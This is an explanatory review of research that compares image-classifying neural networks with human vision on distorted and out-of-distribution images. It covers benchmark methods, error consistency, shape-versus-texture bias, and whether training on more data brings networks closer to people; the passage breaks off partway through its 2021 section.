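# Do larger vision models trained on more data see more like people? Evidence from out-of-distribution tests

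## How human and machine vision are compared

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a category from a fixed list, such as cat, chair or airplane. People also categorize what they see, effortlessly and in a fraction of a second. Since about 2012, classifiers have been good enough to be worth comparing with people. Engineers want to know whether a classifier will fail on pictures that people find easy. Vision scientists hope for a working model of human object recognition whose every part they can inspect and alter.

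Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of very many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called parameters, step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of example images. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) dates the turn to such networks to 2012, when one named AlexNet won a yearly contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training on 1.2 million photographs, AlexNet had to sort 50,000 new ones into 1,000 classes. The contest counted an answer as wrong only if the true class was missing from the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the year before. The contest has not run since 2017, and the best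 networks have since brought the error rate below 1%.

The contest's test photographs resemble its training photographs, so a network can score well by relying on any regularity the two sets share, including some that have little to do with the object. It can't rely on those regularities with out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are test images whose statistics differ from those of the training images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. People recognize a cat in a pencil sketch at once, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a network does too, and whether it gets the same sketches wrong as people do.

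### The networks and what they learn from

Two designs dominate machine vision. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, using the same filter at every position. Its early layers respond to edges and small patches, and its later layers combine those responses over larger and larger regions. AlexNet, for example, is a CNN with 8 layers and about 60 million parameters. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and belongs to the family of CNNs that led the field from 2015 to 2020. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then mixes information between all the patches, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain, so a ViT doesn't have to start from small neighbourhoods as a CNN does. Transformers have been replacing CNNs as the standard since 2020.

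Either design can learn in several ways. In supervised training, every image has a label, and training reduces the network's errors on those labels. Self-supervised training uses no labels. In its common contrastive form, software makes two altered copies of each photograph (cropped, recoloured, blurred), and training makes the network's outputs more similar for the two copies and less similar for different photographs. Researchers then add a simple classifier on top, and only this classifier needs labels. Language supervision replaces the labels with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. Training moved the numbers it computes for an image closer to those for the matching text and further from those for other texts. To classify a picture with CLIP, researchers supply the category names as text and choose the name whose numbers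 are closest to the picture's. CLIP is a vision-language model, a term that also covers systems that produce text about an image.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) aimed to separate the influence of design, training method and data by testing 52 networks of the following kinds.

| Kind of network | Number tested | Images in main training | What guides the training |
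|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional networks | 24 | about 1.2 million (ImageNet) | ImageNet labels |
| Self-supervised ResNet-50 variants | 8 | about 1.2 million | matching altered copies of one image |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 5 | about 1.2 million | labels, on images with small changes designed to mislead the network |
| Vision transformers | 5 | about 1.2 million (three), 14 million (two) | labels |
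| BiT-M (ResNet variants) | 6 | 14 million | labels |
| Noisy Student | 1 | 300 million | labels assigned by another network |
| SWSL (semi-weakly supervised) | 2 | 940 million | loose labels from the web, plus ImageNet labels |
| CLIP | 1 | 400 million | accompanying text |

### Four quantities inside the word "scale"

A scaled-up network may differ from its predecessor in model size, amount of training data, variety of training data or compute, and most large networks differ in all four. Model size is the number of trainable parameters. The amount of training data is the number of images, and variety is how much those images differ in subject, style, viewpoint, lighting and source. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which grows with the size of the network and the number of images it processes, counting repeats. Only variety lacks an agreed unit. The number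 of images is a poor measure of it, because a million frames from one security camera would nearly all show the same car park.

Model size is the easiest factor to vary alone. The six BiT-M networks range from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a 152-layer network four times as wide, and all were trained on the same 14 million images, although the larger ones used more compute per image. The amount of data is harder to isolate. One of the vision transformers in the table, ViT-L, has a version trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and another trained first on 14 million. The larger collection also has about 21,000 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, so the variety of images increased along with the number. The same is true of every other large training set in the table, since none of them just adds more images of the kind in ImageNet.

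Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, instead changed the kind of image and kept the number the same. They repainted each ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so that an elephant kept its outline but lost its skin texture. The new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, is therefore as large as the original, and a ResNet-50 has the same number of parameters whichever dataset it is trained on. Any difference in behaviour between the two models must then come from what the images show.

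Even in that study, a second comparison again changes several quantities at once. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the photographs and the repainted versions together, which doubled the number of images as well as widening their range. They ran 60 passes over the repainted set and 45 over the combined one, or about 72 million and 108 million image presentations, so compute also rose by half. These differences don't invalidate the experiment, but "more data helped" would be a poor description of its outcome.

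### The model-vs-human experiment

Much of the later evidence rests on one benchmark, model-vs-human, which Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021 with its images, the human answers and the code. Its procedure goes back to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), in which Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues wanted people and networks to do the same task on the same pictures.

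A participant sits in a dark room about a metre from a calibrated monitor. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze. The picture follows for 200 milliseconds, three degrees of visual angle across, which is roughly one and a half thumb-widths at arm's length. A patch of random noise then covers the same spot for another 200 milliseconds. After that, 16 icons appear in a four-by-four grid, and the participant has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one. Every trial lasts 2.2 seconds whether the click comes early or late, so a session of 1,280 trials takes 47 minutes without breaks. (For the images that set shape against texture, which entered the benchmark from the texture study, the main text of Geirhos and colleagues gives 300 milliseconds of viewing, while the timing in their appendix adds up with 200.)

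The icons stand for five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). These are the names people usually think of first, such as "dog" for a German shepherd. The researchers started with a longer list of everyday categories and kept those that matched ImageNet's labels unambiguously and had enough pictures. Participants name all 16 before they start, then practise on 320 undistorted images with feedback. During the experiment, they get no feedback on individual answers.

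The benchmark has 17 sets of images. Five apply a single change each: sketches, line drawings made by an edge detector, black silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve each apply a distortion, most at several strengths: loss of colour, false colours, low contrast, blur (low-pass filtering), removal of all but fine detail (high-pass filtering), random pixel noise, rotation, two changes to the image's frequency components (phase noise and power equalisation), and three kinds of controlled warping called eidolons.

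For each of those twelve sets, four people each judged 1,120 or 1,280 images. Between five and ten people judged each of the other five sets. Summed over the sets, this makes 90 observers and 85,120 trials, of which 16,000 (the line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images) come from the earlier texture study. The 2018 experiment on distortions had already measured human accuracy for the twelve graded sets, but it had shown different images to different people, so its data cannot show whether two observers get the same image wrong. The researchers therefore collected new answers, with everyone seeing the same images.

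Four to ten people per set is a small sample compared with online surveys. Geirhos and colleagues defend it as normal in perception research, where a few observers do many trials under controlled conditions, with exact timing, tested eyesight and a fixed viewing distance. This gives clean measurements of each person but less information about how people differ from one another.

The original photographs for the twelve graded sets come from ImageNet's training set. A network trained on ImageNet has therefore very likely already processed the clean original of a picture that it later has to recognise under noise or blur, while the participants see the photograph for the first time. If this has any effect, it favours the network.

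Researchers must also convert an ImageNet network's output into one of the 16 categories. The network gives a probability for each of 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. The benchmark links 227 of those classes to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of which other things, and then averages the probabilities within each category. The 2018 experiment summed them instead. Suppose a network assigns a total probability of 0.40 to 100 dog classes and 0.30 to two elephant classes. Summing gives "dog", but averaging gives "elephant", because the average is 0.15 for the elephant classes and only 0.004 for the dog classes. Averaging is better for this test because ImageNet contains far more dogs than elephants, which biases uncertain networks towards "dog", whereas the test shows every category equally often. CLIP doesn't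 need this conversion. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave a CLIP-type network the 16 names directly, each in 80 phrasings, and averaged the results across phrasings.

People see each image for only 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with the networks fairer. Most of the networks are feedforward, meaning that the image passes through the layers once, from first to last. The brain also has feedback connections, which it can use to revise a first impression if it has time. People can still recognise ordinary objects in a single glance of less than 200 milliseconds. Vision scientists call this ability core object recognition and usually attribute it mainly to a forward sweep of processing. The short exposure and the noise that follows are meant to capture this sweep and limit later processing as much as a behavioural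 experiment can.

The drawback of showing images only briefly is that people have no time to move their eyes over a strange picture, or to work out from a wheel and a handlebar that it must be a bicycle. Geirhos and colleagues point out that human accuracy might be higher with more time. Wolff and colleagues stress that brief presentation also shifts human sensitivity towards coarse structure and away from fine detail. So a network that scores higher than people on this benchmark is better only at recognising what an image shows at a glance. The benchmark does not test judging distances, recognising a particular face or finding one's way through a room.

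### Accuracy, error consistency and shape bias

OOD accuracy is the simplest of the measures. For a network $m$, it is the share of correct answers, averaged first over the strengths $c$ of a distortion and then over the datasets $d$:

$$\text{OOD accuracy}(m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_{c\in C_d}\text{acc}_{d,c}(m)$$

OOD accuracy is the mean of a network's accuracies on the test sets, with each set counting equally however many distortion levels it has. For example, if a network gets 70% of sketches right, and 90%, 60% and 30% of noisy photographs at three strengths of noise, it averages 60% on the noise set, and its OOD accuracy over the two sets is 65%. Pure guessing gives 6.25%, or one in 16. The benchmark leaves out the undistorted level of each set with several distortion levels. It also leaves out levels at which people score below 20%, because there is little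 to learn from comparing a network with people who are guessing.

A network may do well on OOD images only because it is more accurate overall. To account for this, researchers sometimes measure effective robustness, which is the OOD accuracy above what a network's ordinary test accuracy would predict. If networks with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically reach 60% on sketches, a network that scores 80% on photographs and 68% on sketches has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points.

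Accuracy says how many errors there are. For the question whether a network sees as people do, it matters more which images produce them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took over a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters, Cohen's kappa, and applied it to errors. Record for every image only whether each of two observers was right or wrong. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which they agree, both right or both wrong. Two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors have nothing to do with each other would still agree on a share $c_{exp}$, and error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most that was left to gain:

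$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. They share 10 of the 20 errors each makes, compared with 4 expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means that the errors fall on exactly the same images, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and negative values mean less overlap than chance.

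*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler interpretation of kappa when both observers are equally accurate. If the second observer copies the first on some share of the images and otherwise answers independently at the same accuracy, kappa equals the share copied. In the example, copying 37.5% of the results and agreeing by chance on 68% of the remaining 62.5% gives 0.375 + 0.425 = 0.80, the agreement observed. When the observers' accuracies differ, the interpretation is less simple and kappa cannot reach 1.

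The benchmark computes kappa between a network and each person separately for every strength of every distortion, then averages over people, strengths and datasets. Each of these kappas is noisy. In a simulation by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval from 400 images was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and networks on the 2021 benchmark. Averaging over many conditions reduces the noise. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the benchmark with confidence intervals, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks could have been chance, so a ranking based on a few hundredths of kappa is not very reliable.

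Kappa also ignores which wrong answer was given. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, this counts as agreement. A kappa near zero is evidence against a common strategy, but a high kappa doesn't establish one, because different methods can produce the same results. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always return the same result.

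Shape bias asks which cue decides. To measure it, Geirhos and colleagues took 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures and merged them in pairs, so that a cat's outline, for example, came with elephant skin. They used only objects and textures that four well-known networks had recognised correctly on their own. Five images for every pairing of 16 shapes with 16 textures make 1,280, and dropping the 80 in which both belong to the same category leaves 1,200. The instructions to participants mentioned neither shape nor texture; they asked for the object that the participant saw. Shape bias is then

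$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices} + \text{texture choices}}$$

A network that chooses the shape on 400 images, the texture on 600 and something else on 200 has a shape bias of 400 / 1,000 = 0.40, because the 200 other answers are not counted. People score about 0.96.

One weakness of this score is that it leaves out the 200 answers that matched neither shape nor texture. A network with 40 shape choices, 60 texture choices and 1,100 answers that matched neither would also score 0.40, although it recognises almost nothing. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to forcing the cues into conflict. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape features. Both results can be true, because a network may prefer texture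 when the cues conflict and still lose more accuracy when shape is suppressed. It is safest to read shape bias only as a measure of which cue a network prefers when the two conflict.

Published model-vs-human results don't all use the same measures, so comparing them requires checking which ones each result includes. The original 2021 ranking combines error consistency, the raw agreement $c_{obs}$, and the squared difference between human and network accuracy. Where people reach 70% accuracy, a network at 90% does as badly on that last measure as one at 50%. Wolff and colleagues describe the benchmark as OOD accuracy, error consistency and shape bias, with higher accuracy always counted as better.

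### Similarity judgements and brain recordings

The measures so far compare answers, whereas representational alignment compares a network's internal distances between images with human judgements of similarity. Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how differently the network represents the two pictures. Researchers can ask people to rate how similar two pictures are, or to pick the odd one out of three. If people pick the truck from a cat, a dog and a truck, the network matches them when its distance between the cat and the dog is the smallest of the three. A network that matches people on 60 of 100 such triplets is well above the 33 expected by chance. Because the method doesn't use category names, it can compare people and networks on pictures that both classify perfectly.

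Neural alignment is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same images. Experimenters record from single neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway, or scan people's brains. They fit a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units to a neuron's responses to some of the images, then test it on the rest. If predicted and recorded responses to the new images correlate at 0.6, the network accounts for 36% of the variation. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an influential experiment in which networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the firing of inferior temporal neurons. This result encouraged the hope that better classifiers would become better models of the brain without anyone aiming for it.

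A network that improves on one of these measures need not improve on the others. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections that was then considered the best model of the primate object-recognition pathway. Its errors resembled those of an ordinary ResNet-50 and agreed with people's errors no better than ResNet-50's did. Part of the reason is that a weighted sum fitted to a neuron can draw on any information in the network, including information that has little effect on which category the network chooses. A network can therefore predict neurons well and still classify images on a different basis from people. The other measures can also diverge. Two observers with equal accuracy can have a kappa of zero, which means their errors agree no more than chance predicts. A network can choose the shape category on every cue-conflict image where it picks either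 the shape or the texture, yet misclassify most blurred photographs. Its similarity judgements for cats, dogs and trucks can match people's even if it differs from them on which blurred shapes count as cats.

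## 2018 to 2020: why ImageNet-trained networks failed where people did not

By the mid-2010s, networks matched people on ImageNet-style photographs. Both sort such pictures into the 16 everyday categories with about 96% accuracy. The usual explanation of how networks did this also resembled an explanation of human vision. Early layers find edges, later layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car from its parts. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Geirhos and colleagues quote him in their texture study and call this view the shape hypothesis.

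Equal accuracy on photographs is weak evidence that a network sees like people do, because an elephant's outline and skin texture nearly always appear together in photographs. To find out which of the two a network uses, researchers need images in which one cue is missing, damaged or misleading.

### Twelve distortions and one kind of noise too many

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested three CNNs (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on the twelve distortions that later became part of the model-vs-human benchmark. Most distortions came in seven or eight strengths. Contrast, for example, fell from 100% to 1%. They also collected 82,880 human answers for comparison.

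Removing or swapping colours made little difference to people or networks. People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast, with phase noise and with equalised frequency components. They did much better with pixel noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolon distortions.

People who could no longer make out a picture spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while each network's answers were concentrated in a few. Under strong pixel noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything, and under phase noise it mostly answered "dog" or "bird". The summed scoring used in 2018 may explain some of the "dog" answers but hardly explains the "bottle" answers, and Geirhos and colleagues found that class frequencies explained only part of the pattern.

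The human scores at least show that a visual system can cope with distortions it has not met before, since nobody grows up seeing eidolons or uniform pixel noise. People's lifelong experience of seeing in rain, fog and dusk may still help them with damaged images in general.

To find out whether networks could learn to cope, Geirhos and colleagues trained new ones of the ResNet-50 design from scratch on distorted images. Each network that specialised in one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin. The design and the training method were therefore good enough for the task. But the skill stayed with the distortion. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The reverse was also true. To a person, both look like static on an old television. (The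 researchers collected no human answers for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people handle the two about equally well.)

Adding more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem either. Two further networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two types of noise left out, and reached high accuracy on all eight. On the missing noise they scored between 11% and 14%, where guessing gives 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. So more variety in the training images doesn't automatically help a network handle a new distortion.

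Later networks trained on far more images do much better on the same pictures than the networks tested in 2018. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses these roughly 83,000 human trials, with the same three CNNs as baselines.

### Elephant skin on a cat

Earlier findings suggested that networks relied on texture. CNNs could classify images whose overall shape had been scrambled, but did poorly on sketches. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that cannot relate distant parts of an image to one another. The most restricted BagNet uses patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, which hold little more than a bit of fur or a piece of an edge. Even so, the right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs.

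Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from images and found that networks did far worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. But a line drawing differs from a photograph in almost every statistic, so the networks may have failed because they had never processed anything like it. The researchers designed the cue-conflict images to avoid this problem by keeping the look of a natural image.

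The method behind them is called style transfer. Software passes a photograph of a cat and a picture of elephant skin through a trained network. From the cat, it keeps the activity of a deep layer position by position, which preserves the layout of the picture. From the elephant skin, it keeps only a record of which filters tend to respond together. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, this record is

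$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, the Gram matrix $G$ records that fine wrinkles occur together with grey shading, but not where. The software then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until the deep-layer activity it produces resembles the cat's and its Gram matrix resembles the skin's.

In one such pair, ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the original photograph. For the merged image, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. Over the whole set, people had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. AlexNet was the closest to people, although it was the oldest and least accurate of the four networks. ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, also favoured texture, as did a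 ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of ordinary photographs.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version of ImageNet, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Small patches of the repainted images were no longer enough to identify most of them. The most restricted BagNet had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0%, meaning that the correct label was among its five guesses for 10.0% of the images. Training on repainted images also transferred better to photographs than the reverse. The network trained on repainted images reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on photographs, while the one trained on photographs reached 16.4% on repainted images.

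The benefits and drawbacks depended on the mixture. In the table, the corruption error combines errors on images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage (lower is better). The detection score measures how well a system built on the network locates objects in photographs (higher is better).

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy, one guess | Corruption error | Detection score |
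|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| repainted images | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a greater shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. On the distortions from the 2018 study, the network trained only on repainted images came close to human accuracy, except under blur. But on the wider set of corruptions, this network, which had the 81% shape bias, had a slightly higher overall error than the ordinary one, because it did better on noise but worse on blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Training on both repainted and ordinary images produced a clear improvement. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which stylised training images improved robustness independently of shape bias. The repainted images may therefore have helped mainly by adding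 variety.

### How much of the texture bias survives

Later work criticized both the score and the images. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, object that shape bias measures only how much shape counts relative to texture, so a network can score higher because it got worse at texture. They propose an index that measures the quality of a network's shape information in absolute terms. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a related score to measure how well 86 networks use the arrangement of a whole object. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor shape bias fully explained the networks' scores.

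*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice by re-testing ImageNet-trained CNNs on the cue-conflict images. When the networks could give any of their usual answers, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time on average. About three quarters of their answers were neither. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to a preselected set of categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages imply that, among answers naming either the shape or the texture, the share naming the shape was 16% in the first test and 40% in the second, for the same images.

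The textures in these images are also hard for people to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name either the shape or the texture and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. In a control experiment in the texture study, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore, but perhaps many of the participants couldn't tell what the texture was.

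A third problem is that the result depends on how the images are made. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), several networks had a shape bias when the images were simple shapes filled with patches of texture. As the shapes grew, most networks shifted towards texture, and at the largest sizes some had a texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with filled silhouettes. A likely reason, according to Burgert and colleagues, is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture fills the picture while the shape takes up only part of it. They add that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which show outlines and may have nudged them towards shape.

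For their own experiment, they took 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and damaged one feature at a time. Cutting a photograph into nine squares and shuffling them disrupts its global shape, and shuffling 36 squares disrupts local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduces texture. Each of 20 people judged every photograph, but in only one version, and chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept after the damage.

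| Observer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the 36 squares were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this loss that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

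The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because the two manipulations did unequal damage. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal in place, while the 36-square shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial block edges, which may themselves confuse a network. It is safer to compare the network with people on each manipulation separately. People lost 2% of their accuracy on smoothed images and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network did depend on texture more than people did. It also depended more on intact local contours.

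With modern training, the same ResNet-50 design lost much less accuracy in every column of the table, so a texture bias is not inherent in the design of CNNs. CLIP came closest to people, but its network design, data and training all differ, so the table can't show which of them was responsible. Standard ImageNet training did produce networks that relied on small-scale detail more than people do, and changing the training images while keeping the number of parameters fixed shifted what the networks relied on.

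### Networks that fail together

The errors networks made on individual images were a separate reason to doubt that they saw like people. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs on line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images with those of the people from the texture study. On the cue-conflict images, error consistency averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, no better than the 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. The networks agreed strongly with each other. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, even though they have 121 and 18 layers and their connections differ.

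Part of the gap between people and networks is built into the measure. On cue-conflict images, only the shape category counts as correct, so people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 got 18%. Two observers this far apart have to disagree on many images. With accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the most they can agree is $1-|p_1-p_2|$, here 0.405, while chance gives 0.324. Kappa therefore cannot exceed

$$\kappa_{max} = \frac{0.405-0.324}{1-0.324} \approx 0.12$$

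ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. On the line drawings, where people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 got 14%, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.05. On these two tests, then, a kappa near zero mostly reflects the networks' much lower accuracy.

Silhouettes are a fairer test, because ResNet-50's 54% accuracy was closer to the human average of 75%, so kappa could have reached about 0.55. Networks agreed with people more on silhouettes, and this agreement rose with ImageNet accuracy, which explained about a quarter of the variation. But networks still agreed with each other more than people did. On ordinary photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate, agreement with people fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, although only two people supplied the human answers. The networks had their own error patterns, but the famous contrast between kappas of 0.331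 and 0.068 exaggerates the difference.

The same caution applies to an encouraging result from this study. The ResNet-50 with an 81% shape bias reached an error consistency (kappa) of 0.195 with people on cue-conflict images. The shape counts as the correct answer on these images, so any network that chooses it more often becomes more accurate and has a higher maximum possible kappa.

Geirhos and colleagues did not determine why such different designs failed on the same images. All the networks had learned from the same 1.2 million photographs, so the training data is an obvious possible cause.

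### New photographs and effective robustness

The noisy images and elephant-skinned cats were artificial. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) instead tested networks on unmodified photographs from new sources. Their main test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets, but every standard network is less accurate on the new one. Other tests used household objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) and frames from videos. In all, they evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions.

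Calculating effective robustness requires a prediction of how well a network should do on the new photographs. To get one, Taori and colleagues plotted 78 standard networks, all trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. (The curve is a straight line once each accuracy $p$ has been converted to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Effective robustness is a network's distance above that curve:

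$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

The 78 networks ranged from AlexNet to far more accurate recent designs, and their accuracy on the original ImageNet test predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Better designs did better on the new photographs, but only by about as much as this relationship predicted. This is early evidence against a special benefit from model size or design alone.

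A network can have high effective robustness and still be useless if its training method lowers accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test images, so Taori and colleagues also compared each modified network with its unmodified version. For example, training on images with small misleading changes gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ones.

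Most other techniques helped little on new photographs. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$), so a network that handles the 2018 distortions well may be no more robust to photographs from a new source.

More training data was the main exception. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of the classes in the full ImageNet collection had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5, and Noisy Student, with 300 million images, reached 1.1. Noisy Student therefore lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images scored −0.23. The number of images doesn't explain these results, since the network that gained the most was trained on only part of the full ImageNet collection, which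 has about 14 million images. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, though these networks also differ in design and training method.

The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Extra data added as much as 29.1 points of effective robustness, although again not for every network. Other methods also helped. One combination of image-altering techniques gained 11.2 points without extra data, and one network trained on deliberately misleading images gained 22.7. The finding that little besides data helps therefore holds much better for ordinary photographs than for the sketches and painted images in tests such as model-vs-human.

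Taori and colleagues also varied the amount of data directly, training networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images and, in a separate experiment, on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Networks trained on more data were more accurate on both the old and new photographs, but their effective robustness was the same. The researchers note that all of these training sets were smaller than ImageNet and came from a single source, and that a benefit might appear only once ordinary accuracy is close to its limit. Testing that would take training sets many times the size of ImageNet.

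## 2021: training on far more images

In their controlled experiment, Taori and colleagues could only make ImageNet smaller. Few university groups had the resources to make training sets much larger, but by 2021 several networks trained on such sets were free to download. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues compared 12 of them with 40 networks trained on ImageNet alone, using the 17 image sets and human answers from the model-vs-human benchmark. The largest training set had 940 million images, nearly 800 times as many as ImageNet.

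The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 image sets. But people still agreed with one another about which images are hard much more than any network agreed with people. Networks trained on ten to a thousand times more images came closer to that level of agreement on some sets but not all, so Geirhos and colleagues call the result a partial success.

### More images, higher accuracy

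In the published tables, the 40 networks trained only on ImageNet have an average OOD accuracy of 0.548, and the 12 trained on larger datasets average 0.699. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, reached 0.829, far above the human average. ViT-L, trained on 14 million images, reached 0.733, also above the human average.

Most of the eight self-supervised networks did about as well as ordinary CNNs. The exceptions were three versions of a network called SimCLR, which did unusually well on images with pixel noise, low contrast or high-pass filtering. Geirhos and colleagues compared them with supervised networks whose training images had been cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same ways as SimCLR's. The supervised networks did just as well, so the improvement came from these alterations rather than from learning without labels. The widest SimCLR network had an OOD accuracy of 0.677,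 the same as a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images. It was four times as wide as the ResNet-50 but was trained only on ImageNet.

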